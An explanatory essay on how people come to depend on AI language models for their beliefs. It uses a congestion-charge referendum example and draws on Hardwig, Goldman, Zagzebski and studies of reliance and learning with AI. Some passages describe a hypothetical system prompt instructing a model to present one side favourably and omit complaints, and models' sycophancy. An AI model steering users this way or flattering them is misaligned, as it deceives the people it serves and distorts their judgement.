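# Epistemic dependence on AI: learning faster and being steered faster

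## What it means to depend on an AI for one's beliefs

Epistemic dependence is reliance on another person or a system for what one believes, knows or understands. Everyone depends on others a good deal in this way, as patients do on doctors, drivers on mechanics, and newspaper readers on reporters. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people have also come to depend on language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other assistants that answer questions in ordinary prose and can discuss their answers. People use them to find facts and to think through arguments, decisions and values. These conversations can teach people a subject quickly, but they can also move people just as quickly to a view that somebody else chose for them.

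### The congestion charge

Suppose a mid-sized city is about to hold a referendum on the council's plan to charge drivers £5 a day to bring a car into the centre on weekdays and to spend the money on buses. One resident drives in three days a week, has read almost nothing about the plan and leans against it. One evening before the vote, she discusses it with a language model for an hour. By the end she supports the charge and would put her confidence at about 80%.

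Suppose first that she leaves the conversation able to argue for her view. She can explain that a modest fee shortens queues because some drivers whose trips matter little to them will travel at another hour or take the bus, and on a road near capacity, removing a few cars can cut the delay a lot. She can also give the case against the fee, that it falls hardest on people like the cleaner whose shift starts before the first bus. She can say what would change her mind back, such as the council spending the money on something else. The next day a neighbour asks whether electric cars should be exempt, which the conversation didn't cover. She works out that an exemption might reduce fumes but would do little for the queue, since an electric car takes up as much road as any other.

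Now suppose she holds the same view with the same 80% confidence after the same hour, but can only repeat it. She says the charge cuts congestion and pays for buses. When the neighbour asks why it would cut congestion, she repeats the claim in slightly different words. She has no answer about electric cars and reaches for her phone.

The two versions differ partly in what she can now do with her belief and partly in something outside her head, which is whether the conversation would have ended somewhere else if the facts about the charge had been different. She changed her mind in an hour in both versions, and by the same amount, so a survey before and after that evening would show no difference between them. Her vote would also be the same.

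These don't always go together. A model that reports the evidence fairly may still leave a resident able only to repeat the conclusion, while a model that somebody has set up to win votes may leave her able to discuss the issue fluently, using true arguments that all favor one side.

### Dependence, deference and understanding

The philosopher John Hardwig gave epistemic dependence its name. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) begins with two of his own beliefs, that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor. He had no evidence for either, only evidence about other people. In his formula, B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe some proposition *p*. B's reasons concern A, who has done the inquiry and knows the field, and don't bear directly on *p*.

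B, who relies on A, may not have done the inquiry and may lack the competence to do it, to judge A's evidence or even to follow it. Hardwig, who had struggled with freshman calculus, said he was in that position with relativity. If B seeks a second opinion and C vouches for A, B then depends on C. Hardwig thought that anyone who tried to avoid all such dependence would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, though whether his reasoning also justifies trusting an AI is a separate question.

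*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, starts from Hardwig's point that nobody can master every subject, and adds that AI systems may increasingly stand between people and the experts they rely on. The resident depends on the model, which depends in turn on whatever traffic planners and economists have written. It is not obvious that a language model "has good reasons" for anything, but on the view Marchal and colleagues adopt, its outputs can be justified even if it doesn't understand truth, so long as it tracks the truth reliably. Hardwig's formula then becomes something like "I have good reasons to believe that this model is reliable about road pricing", and the resident probably has few such reasons.

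Deference is narrower than dependence. To defer is to believe something because a source says so, without weighing the reasons oneself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* uses "testimonially-based belief" for any case where someone tells us something and we accept it. A person can do that while still checking the claim against what she knows, so acceptance alone is not deference. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper on how a model's displayed reasoning affects its users, describes a stricter idea that philosophers call the pre-emption thesis, in which a trusted authority's word replaces one's own weighing of the evidence instead of adding to it as ordinary evidence would. The resident defers in this sense if she stops weighing the evidence once she has the model's verdict, but not if she considers that verdict alongside her own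 experience of the buses.

Understanding means grasping why something is so. A person shows it when she explains the matter, answers objections to it and handles new cases without help. She has to do this without help because even the resident who can only repeat answers would produce a decent paragraph on electric cars with her phone in her hand. People don't need to understand everything they believe. If she uses the model to look up the first bus and gets 6.10, she can simply accept the answer, and she loses nothing if the timetable is right. She does need to understand the charge, because she has to weigh queues against fares and drivers against bus passengers, and may have to defend her conclusion to people who weigh them differently.

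### Offloading, over-reliance and steering

Cognitive offloading is the use of an outside tool, such as a shopping list or a calculator, to do mental work that one would otherwise do oneself. The resident might ask the model what the charge would cost her in a year, and it would multiply £5 by three days by 46 working weeks to get £690. Offloading that sum does not harm her view of the charge. But if she also asks the model whether £690 is a fair price for shorter queues and better buses, she offloads the judgement she has to make in the referendum.

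Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025). They argue that losing some speed at mental arithmetic matters little because calculators are very reliable and the skill is narrow. They worry more about language models, which people use for reasoning, writing and judgement, and which are not yet reliably correct at any of them.

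Offloading or deference becomes over-reliance when a person follows an AI where it is mistaken, or hands it a judgement that she has reason to make herself. Ibrahim and colleagues use the word for a behaviour, which is different from trust, a state of mind. A person may trust a model and still check its answer, or distrust it and copy the answer anyway because she is short of time. One of their examples is a court brief in which lawyers cited six cases that a language model had made up. A search of the law reports was enough to expose the error. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that life choices and ethical judgements have no such benchmark, so over-reliance is harder to detect in them. The congestion charge falls somewhere in between, because its effect on traffic is a matter of fact but its fairness is not.

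Steering, by contrast, describes the adviser's side of the exchange. To steer a person is to move her belief towards a position that the adviser, or those who shape the adviser, have fixed regardless of the evidence. A teacher who argues for the charge because the studies favour it is not steering, even if every pupil ends up agreeing, because she would have argued differently if the studies had found something else. An adviser can often steer without lying, by carefully selecting which truths to tell, and the fixed position may happen to be correct. Steering can also be unintentional, which matters for language models because training can give them a lean that nobody asked for.

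### How people train and instruct a language model

Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the developers adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until the predictions fit the training text well. To produce an answer, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

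Researchers disagree about what a model acquires in this way. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), who are among the stronger sceptics, describe generation in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* as a random walk through a graph of words, and conclude that nothing inside the process separates a true continuation from a false one. Marchal and colleagues write that models trained this way store "a vast amount of information about the world" in their parameters. This dispute matters less to the resident than the fact that models learn from what people have written. Whoever has written most about road pricing will probably have had the most influence on the model's picture of it.

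After this stage, a model can continue text but is a poor adviser, so developers train it further. In one common method, human raters pick the better of two answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Developers also write guidelines on what counts as better, and sometimes use other models to apply them. This training shapes the assistant's manners and reflects the developer's choices about caution, tone and contested politics. Raters may well prefer answers that agree with them, which is one suspected source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate.

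The third influence is applied last and is the easiest to change. A company or public body that builds a service on somebody else's model is called the operator, and it can place instructions, known as the system prompt, before every conversation. Users don't usually see them. Most system prompts are routine, telling the model to discuss only parking permits, for example, or to answer in English. But suppose the council offers residents an assistant whose system prompt tells it to present the charge favourably and leave out the shopkeepers' complaints, while a drivers' association offers one with the opposite instructions. Both assistants could run on the same model, and residents would see much the same chat window.

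AI companies also have commercial interests. OpenAI has reported that its ChatGPT advertising pilot reached more than $100 million in annualised revenue in under six weeks. Advertising gives the company a financial interest in what its users go on to do, though the revenue is not evidence that advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers.

### One adviser, a billion people

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. At a briefing on 2 December, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion users, over 100 million of them paying, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), lists the company's earlier disclosures, which begin at 100 million weekly users in November 2023, a twelvefold rise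 in about three years.

OpenAI's rivals also have many users. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, a Polish news report, gives a billion people a month for Google's Gemini app, and more than a billion a month for Meta AI as of autumn 2025. It warns against comparing these figures with OpenAI's weekly count, which may miss people who open an app only once a month. All of these figures come from the companies themselves, and many people will be counted in more than one. They also don't show how many users discuss politics with a model and how many want a recipe. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for a wider range of tasks, the longer they have had it.

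Very few models produce these conversations. Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reported that OpenAI made a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the default for everyone on its Free and Go plans around the time ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users. Only about one in twelve users pays, according to the December figures, so such a default reaches most users.

People who rely on the same model tend to share its mistakes. If 50,000 residents discuss the charge with 50,000 different friends, some friends will overrate it and others will underrate it, so many of the errors should cancel. But if those residents all ask one model that underrates the cost to shopkeepers, most of them will hear the same underestimate. The model's answers will vary with the wording of the question and with chance, but the errors will still lean in the same direction. A bias too slight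 for any one resident to notice could still matter in a close vote.

### How a conversation differs from a book or a search engine

Books and search engines also select what a reader sees. An author decides what goes into the chapter on road pricing, and a search engine ranks the pages about it. But a search engine gives the reader several documents by different people, some of whom will disagree. Quattrociocchi and colleagues emphasize that the user judges these documents, whereas a language model gives one finished answer in which the differences between the sources have disappeared. The distinction is less clear now that assistants search the web themselves, and OpenAI says that use of search in ChatGPT nearly tripled in a year. An answer based on a search may include links, but the model still chose the pages and wrote the account of them, and a reader who doesn't follow the links has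 only that account.

The model also tailors its reasons to one listener. If the resident mentions that her sister runs a shop in the centre, the next reply can be about shops. The model can drop the economics if it bores her, or explain it a third time from another angle. Marchal and colleagues expect future systems to remember a user's history and preferences over long periods and to anticipate needs before the user states them. Mediasat reports that OpenAI's agents, which it calls dots, already monitor a user's connected email and calendar and flag things unprompted, so the selection can start before the user asks anything.

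A model can also answer objections. When the resident thinks of a difficulty halfway through a chapter, a book can't respond, so the difficulty stays with her. A model replies within seconds. If the reply is sound, the model is doing what a good tutor does, and this is probably the main reason an hour with a model can teach so much. But if the reply only sounds convincing, she loses the doubt that might have sent her to look elsewhere. She will find it hard to tell the difference, and the tone of the reply won't help her much. Ibrahim and colleagues note that models tend to state invented material as fluently and confidently as fact, and that users can mistake polish for reliability.

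Finally, the resident's conversation exists only on her account, so opponents of the charge will not see which of their arguments the model left out and will have no chance to supply them. A slanted book, by contrast, is the same for every reader, so a reviewer can find the fault and publish it. Rival campaigners will answer a slanted leaflet with their own within days.

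## When it is reasonable to take an AI's word

Most people who ask a model about road pricing can't check its answer against the original studies, but they couldn't check a traffic engineer's answer either. Philosophers have argued for decades about when to believe experts. Much of what they say also applies to AI models, but some of their advice, such as checking whether several experts agree, works much less well with models.

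### Hardwig's argument for deferring

Hardwig claimed more than that people may rely on experts. He thought that a rational layperson often ought not to make up her own mind at all. He confined the argument to matters on which there is evidence, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. The evidence that bears on a person's beliefs is more than she could gather or follow in a lifetime.
2. She can still have good reasons to think that somebody else has gathered it.
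3. Somebody who has carried out a long and systematic inquiry is less likely to be wrong than somebody who hasn't.
4. Without the expert's training, she can't reliably tell whether the expert's reasons are good, or whether her own objections to them are.
5. So where she has reason to think that expert opinion exists, she should adopt it rather than judge for herself.

Hardwig's claim about a patient's own objections is the hardest to accept. A patient may think of a real difficulty with a diagnosis, but in his view only someone with medical training can judge whether it matters, so she may have to drop an objection that still seems good to her. He even advised patients against reading up on an illness and then diagnosing themselves, which is close to what some people now do with a chatbot.

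Experts also take each other's word. Hardwig described a particle physics paper with 99 authors, who had searched more than two million photographs to find 47 relevant events. Many of them would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. If the paper contains knowledge, either a person can know something by taking other people's word for it, or only the group as a whole knows what the paper reports.

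He allowed exceptions. A layperson may refuse to defer if she has grounds to think the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to her than to another expert, who can test the argument itself. If the best experts disagree, she should suspend belief or admit that she is choosing on a basis other than reason.

The argument also requires the chain of trust to end with someone who has the evidence. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models reliably pass on information without having the reasons for it, which people worked out beforehand. When a model summarises a real traffic study, the resident is ultimately trusting the people who counted the cars. When it invents a study, nobody in the chain has the evidence, but the two answers may look the same to her.

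### Thinking for oneself, by degrees

Immanuel Kant listed "think for oneself" among the basic rules for avoiding error. Hardwig thought this ideal was romantic, though he acknowledged the worry behind it, which is how someone who suspends her own judgement can be sure that her adviser is informing her and not misleading her. The resident could spend a month on transport economics and stop depending on anyone for the basics, but she can't do the same for medicine, law and her car.

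In *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026) also start from Kant, but they treat autonomy as a matter of degree. They reject both an extreme and a weak form of epistemic egoism, the view that a person's beliefs should ultimately rest on her own powers. They describe four typical features of an autonomous person, each of which she can have to a greater or lesser degree: she figures things out herself, trusts others with good reason, forms beliefs without bypassing her own competences, and believes conscientiously. Trusting a good mechanic therefore counts towards her autonomy.

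Their main example is Agnes, who uses Grammarly to correct her writing. She has minimal autonomy in doing so if she is nine years old, but a high degree of it if she is a professional editor, presumably because she can then judge each suggestion. Bracker and van Woudenberg also describe "autonomy self-deception", in which someone keeps an illusion of competence while becoming dependent on the tool. The resident who can only repeat that the charge cuts congestion would be an example if she believed she could explain why.

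This view seems better than either Kant's rule or a general duty to defer, but it depends heavily on what "with good reason" means. What would count as a good reason to trust a model about road pricing?

### Choosing between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought Hardwig had made the layperson's trust sound too blind. A novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have her own reasons for preferring one expert to another. Goldman suggested five kinds of evidence she could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, interests and biases, and track records.

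Goldman thought that track records might be the best of these, but a novice who doesn't know the subject seems unable to check an expert's past answers. He replied that she can't check some claims when the expert makes them but can easily check them later. Hardly anyone can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Likewise, a driver who can't diagnose an engine can hear that it runs again after the repair.

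Judging an AI by its track record works for many uses, because people can soon check whether the bus came at 6.10 or a spreadsheet formula gave the right total. But a good record on timetables is little evidence about road pricing, and a resident voting on a road charge won't learn what it does to the queues until long after the vote. Developers also keep replacing their models. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues report in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that when one of them asked ChatGPT in March 2023, it dated the Mona Lisa to 1802, about three centuries too late. That error is no reason to distrust a 2026 model on art history, but a good record with last year's model is likewise only partial evidence that this year's is reliable. Marchal and colleagues want trust in AI to depend on demonstrated competence, falsifiability and "epistemically virtuous behaviors".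 Falsifiability matters here because a track record is meaningful only if the claims in it could have been proved wrong.

Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A language model has no salary or shares, but its developer has investors and its operator may want to win a referendum. If the resident finds that the council runs the assistant, she should put less trust in its answers about the council's plan, but she won't know how much less because she can't see the system prompt. Heersmink and colleagues similarly argue that most users can't inspect the training data or the algorithm, which makes it hard for them to judge how much to trust the model.

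A model's test scores are the closest thing it has to credentials. Goldman gave credentials weight because established experts award them to people who have mastered the methods of the field. A high score shows that the model can answer exam questions, which is weaker evidence than a credential, at least for a local question like the resident's about a particular road and bus service.

That leaves the model's arguments, which the resident sees most. Goldman described two ways an argument can justify a listener in accepting its conclusion. Sometimes she can judge the premises and whether they support the conclusion. When she can't, she may still notice that one expert answers every objection while a rival can't answer that expert's objections, and infer that the first expert probably knows more. Goldman considered quick, smooth replies a much weaker sign of expertise, because skilled debaters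 and coached witnesses give them too. A model replies quickly and smoothly to nearly everything, whether or not it is right. An ordinary chat also includes no rival expert, so the resident can't compare how well each side answers the other's objections.

### Ten opinions from one model

Suppose ten neighbours all tell the resident that the charge will shorten queues. Their agreement may not be strong evidence if they all asked the same model. Goldman gave the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once a novice has taken the guru's opinion into account, she learns nothing more from his followers' agreement.

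He showed this with Bayes' rule, which sets out how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Let H be the claim that the charge will shorten queues, and let X and Y stand for two advisers each believing H. If only X's opinion is known, the resident should multiply her odds on H by

P(X given H) / P(X given not-H).

If Y agrees, she should multiply them again by

P(Y given X and H) / P(Y given X and not-H).

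Suppose advisers X and Y each endorse H 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. X's endorsement multiplies a listener's odds on H by 4, taking her from 50% to 80%. If Y's errors are independent of X's, Y's agreement multiplies her odds by 4 again, and she reaches 94%. Ten independent advisers who all endorsed H would take her odds past a million to one. But if Y simply repeats X, Y will agree with X whether H is true or false, so Y's agreement multiplies her odds by 1. She stays at 80% however many advisers like Y she asks.

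A neighbour who repeats an AI model's view adds no support for it if he is no more likely to repeat it when it is true than when it is false. This holds even if he passes the view on only 40% of the time, because he forgets or talks about something else.

Asking several companies' models is better than asking one model several times, but probably by less than it seems. Developers train their models in similar ways and on much of the same public text, so a common mistake in that text can turn up in all of them. Suppose a second model agrees with the first 90% of the time when the first is right about H, and 70% of the time when it is wrong. The extra fraction is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, which moves the resident from 80% to 84% instead of 94%. These figures are invented, and the real ones will differ by subject and by pair of models. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice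 could treat experts as independent unless she had evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in one field so often learn from the same third party, and his objection applies even more strongly to models that have learned from the same websites.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but holds that opinions can sometimes add something even when they aren't independent. He thinks Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. The guru case is at least open to doubt, since a follower who chose him carefully from among many gurus gives some evidence that he is worth following. But the neighbours give little evidence of this kind if they used whichever model their phones offered them.

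A neighbour's agreement with the model can still be useful evidence after he has asked it. On Goldman's account, that depends on whether he might have noticed an error the model made. His agreement is useful if he checked the model's claims against the council's traffic counts, or tried hard to find a flaw in its reasoning and failed.

The same calculation applies to a sycophantic model. If the resident tells the model her opinion and it would have agreed whether she was right or wrong, its agreement is no better evidence than a follower's, even if it feels to her like a second opinion.

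### Replacing one's own reasons

So far the model's word has been one more piece of evidence for the resident to weigh. According to Baril's review of *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a stronger view, the pre-emption thesis, which holds that an authority's word should replace a person's other reasons. She adds that the word has the same force whatever the authority believes, so if the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had equal reason to believe that.

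On Zagzebski's account, a source is an authority for a person who conscientiously judges that she will do better by believing it than by working the matter out herself. Doing better means ending up with a belief that survives her own careful reflection. Zagzebski counts thermometers and satellite navigation as authorities, so being a machine doesn't rule out a language model.

Letting a model's answer replace one's own reasons, instead of adding it to them, can lead to more correct answers. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions about transport right, and the resident overrules it on 20 of the questions because she has a strong hunch. If her hunches are right 8 times and the model would have been right the other 12, she finishes with 86, four fewer than if she had ignored her hunches. The result reverses if she can spot the model's mistakes. If she overruled it only 10 times and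 was right on 7 of them, she would finish with 94.

*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) objects to the thesis using the case where a person and an authority already agree, perhaps for the same reasons. It seems odd for the person to discard her own good reasons because an expert shares them. *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) accepts that an authority's word pre-empts other reasons but rejects Zagzebski's explanation, which she modelled on a theory of political authority. Baril doubts that deference suits everyone in moral and religious matters, where reaching a view through one's own understanding may be part of living well.

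Letting an AI's verdict pre-empt, or replace, one's own reasons looks reasonable on narrow questions where the model has a long track record and the user has none. It looks much less reasonable for the charge, because the resident knows things about her own street that the model doesn't, and the model's verdict may change with her phrasing. If she gets one answer when she asks why the charge is unfair and another when she asks why it is fair, it isn't clear which answer should replace her reasons.

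### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers can test whether people can spot a model's mistakes. Max Schemmer and colleagues, in *Should I Follow AI-Based Advice?* (2022), proposed measuring reliance on correct and incorrect advice separately. A person answers a question, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. One ratio measures how often she switches to the right answer when she was wrong and the advice was right. The other measures how often she keeps her answer when she was right and the advice was wrong. Reliance is appropriate to the extent that both ratios are high.

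In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no questions, the resident's first answers are right on 60 and the model's are right on 80. Both are right on 50 questions and both are wrong on 10. On 30 she is wrong and the model is right, and she switches on 24, so her ratio for taking good advice is 24/30, or 80%. On the remaining 10 she is right and the model is wrong, and she keeps her answer on only 3, so her ratio for resisting bad advice is 3/10, or 30%. If she keeps her answer whenever the model agrees with her, she ends with 50 + 24 + 3 = 77 right answers.

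The advice helped her, since she would have scored 60 without it, but someone who copied the model every time would have scored 80, with ratios of 100% and 0%. To beat the model, she has to resist more of its errors. She would score 82 if she held firm on 8 of the 10 instead of 3. Neither a survey of how much she trusts the model nor a count of how often she follows it would show this difference.

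The ratio for resisting bad advice is hard to estimate with a good model because the model makes so few mistakes. If it were right on 98 questions out of 100, the ratio would be based on at most two cases. Experimenters therefore usually need to plant wrong answers.

### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did this with problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates who knew some physics, chemistry and mathematics but would struggle to solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. One group of 25 saw only the answers. Each of the other four groups, also of 25, saw the answers with either the model's full reasoning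 trace (the working it generates before it answers), a summary of that trace, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or an explanation arguing both for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
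| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by under 4, and the smaller increase could easily be chance. The full trace did not change acceptance of wrong answers, and it tied with the two-sided explanation on overall accuracy. On the paper's measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, people who saw no explanation did worst, at 47.3%, against 40.9% for those who saw the two-sided version. The two-sided explanation did have the lowest acceptance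 of wrong answers, which is promising, but with groups this small the result needs repeating.

More worryingly, participants judged answers less accurately when they found the reasoning trace helpful. In those cases they accepted 87% of answers and judged correctly 56% of the time. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 36% of answers and judged correctly 67% of the time. They were also poor judges of where an explanation came from. In 83% of cases, they rated the one-sided explanation as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. They gave the trace that DeepSeek R1 had actually produced the same rating in 56.5% of cases.

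Earlier research gives some support to the broader worry. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Kim and others in which explanations from language models made people rely more on the models' answers, whether correct or incorrect, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on the incorrect ones. Explanations may well teach people something and also make them more likely to accept errors.

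Most participants in the 2026 study didn't commit to an answer before they saw the model's, so its figures measure how often people accepted the model's answers and can't be used to calculate Schemmer's two ratios. But both methods need questions with known correct answers. The resident could take such a test on what happened to queues in cities that already charge drivers, but not on whether £5 a day is fair. If she changes her mind about fairness because of the model's answer, nobody can score whether she was right to follow it.

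## Understanding, and whether learning with AI produces it

Suppose the congestion charge would shorten the queues, and the resident believes this because a reliable model told her so. Her belief is true, and she may have had good reason to accept it, but she may not understand why it is true. Experiments on learning with AI suggest that how she used the model makes a good deal of difference to whether she does.

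### What understanding adds to a correct belief

The philosopher Alison Hills treats understanding why something is so as a set of abilities. A person who understands can follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. Given only the reasons, she can draw the conclusion herself. She can also handle a similar case where the reasons differ.

The resident could fake an explanation by memorising the sentence that removing a few cars from a road near capacity cuts the delay a lot, and reciting it to her neighbour. To find out whether she can draw the conclusion herself, he would have to give her only the reasons. He might tell her that the main road into another town is almost full at eight in the morning, that one driver in ten could easily travel at ten instead, and that the council is considering charging drivers £5 before nine. If she understands how the charge works, she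 should be able to predict shorter queues at eight.

A changed case is harder to answer from memory. Suppose the road is half empty. There is no queue to shorten, so a congestion charge would raise money but do little for traffic. Or suppose the road is full, but nearly everyone on it has to be at work by nine and lives far from a bus stop. Most of them would pay and drive anyway. A resident who has only learned that charges cut congestion will predict shorter queues in both cases.

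These abilities are still useful to her after the conversation ends. If the council announces a week before the vote that it will exempt everyone who starts work before nine, a resident who understands the charge can see that it will now hardly shorten the morning queue. One who doesn't will keep believing what was true of the old plan, with no way of telling that it is out of date. A resident who understands the charge can still rely on other people, taking the traffic counts on trust while seeing how they support the conclusion.

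Researchers who study AI and learning mostly test something narrower, such as whether a person can solve a new fraction problem without help, which is a very simple changed case. They rarely ask people to explain their answers and hardly ever use open questions like the resident's, so their results are better evidence about skill than about understanding in Hills's full sense.

### Why people overrate what they understand

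People misjudged their own understanding before chatbots existed. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out how the devices worked. Afterwards, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

A model's fluent explanation can strengthen the illusion, because following an explanation feels a lot like being able to give it. The resident may talk with the model for an hour without finding out whether she can give the explanation or only follow it. The model supplies any step she forgets and, when her question is muddled, answers what she probably meant to ask. She could find out in five minutes by closing the chat and writing down why the charge would work, along with one town where it wouldn't.

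Mathias Stadler, a professor at LMU Munich, described an early experiment of this kind in Refractor's *Are Chatbots Eroding Our Thinking Abilities?* He asked 91 students to research nanoparticles in sunscreen, which they knew little about, and then write an explanation without notes. Half used Google and half used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users found the task very easy, but Stadler said "they gave surprisingly bad answers". Similarly, participants in the exam study by Palod and colleagues judged answers less accurately when they had found the model's reasoning helpful.

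### Working alone after working with AI

Students usually get more answers right with a chatbot open, so researchers need to test them again without it to see what they have learned. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments that did this with 1,222 adults recruited online. One group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and a control group worked through the same problems without it. The researchers then removed the sidebar and gave both groups three more questions. They had supplied the model with the solution to every practice problem, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply.

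Participants with the AI did better than the control group while they had it. On the last three questions, after it had gone, they did worse:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

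The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could reach 3 by copying. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the AI group kept more of its weakest members. In the next experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short pretest that everyone took without AI, and the gap shrank to 6 points.

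The evidence on persistence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Participants faced no penalty for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping a question as giving up. People who had used the AI skipped clearly more often in the reading experiment and in the first fractions experiment. But in the larger, better-designed fractions experiment, the difference in skip rates (10% versus 7%) could easily be chance. Participants also earned no extra money for right answers, so they had less reason to keep going than a student preparing for an exam.

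In that larger experiment, participants also reported how they had used the AI. The 61% who had mainly used it to get answers went on to solve 65% of the test problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so these results don't establish that answers do harm and hints don't. The 12% who said they hadn't used it solved 89%, well above the control group, although both groups had practised without AI. The non-users presumably did better because of the kind of people they were, and the same could be true of the people who asked for hints. All these groups had scored about equally on the pretest, but it had only three easy questions.

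The simplest explanation for the results is lost practice. People get better at fractions by doing them, and somebody who copies the answers to eleven problems misses that practice. Liu and colleagues suggest two further causes. Instant answers may change how long people expect a problem to take, so that working alone feels like more effort. People who never struggle with a problem may also fail to learn what they are capable of. The experiments didn't test either idea. They also measured performance immediately after a session of about 15 minutes, so it isn't known whether the effect would last until the next day.

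In a longer experiment, published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had about 1,000 high-school students practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a GPT-4 tutor designed to give hints and withhold answers, or no AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports that students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those with no AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without the chatbot. The hint-giving tutor also improved practice scores. But *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports that its users did about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI. Oreopoulos and colleagues suspect that some students lost interest once they realised the tutor wouldn't give them the answers.

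Models released since GPT-4 came out in 2023 make fewer mistakes and give better explanations, but this may not help students learn much more. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, reports no significant difference between model versions, though it discusses only ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5 and gave it the right answers in advance, and people still did worse afterwards. A more accurate model may even give students less reason to work a problem out for themselves.

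### A month of checking headlines

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer, with three sessions over four weeks. Participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. In each session they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, judged them again, and then judged new items without help. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people of the right answer, and before the study they dropped the 6 of 55 items it had got wrong. Of the 105 people they recruited, 67 completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks.

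Participants were 21 percentage points more accurate after talking to the chatbot. But they also judged new items alone at the end of each session, and their accuracy on these was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. They recognised real news about as well as before, so almost all of the decline came from accepting fakes as real.

As Rani and colleagues acknowledge, the study had no comparison group of people who judged headlines for a month without AI. Participants may have got bored, or the later fakes may have been harder to spot. Accuracy at the start of each session, before that day's chatbot conversation, fell by 6.8 points over the month, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so there may have been no decline. Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger fall at the end of sessions came partly from tiredness or short-term dependence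 on the chatbot. The study provides fairly good evidence that a month of correct answers didn't teach people to spot fakes, but only weak evidence that the chatbot made them worse at it.

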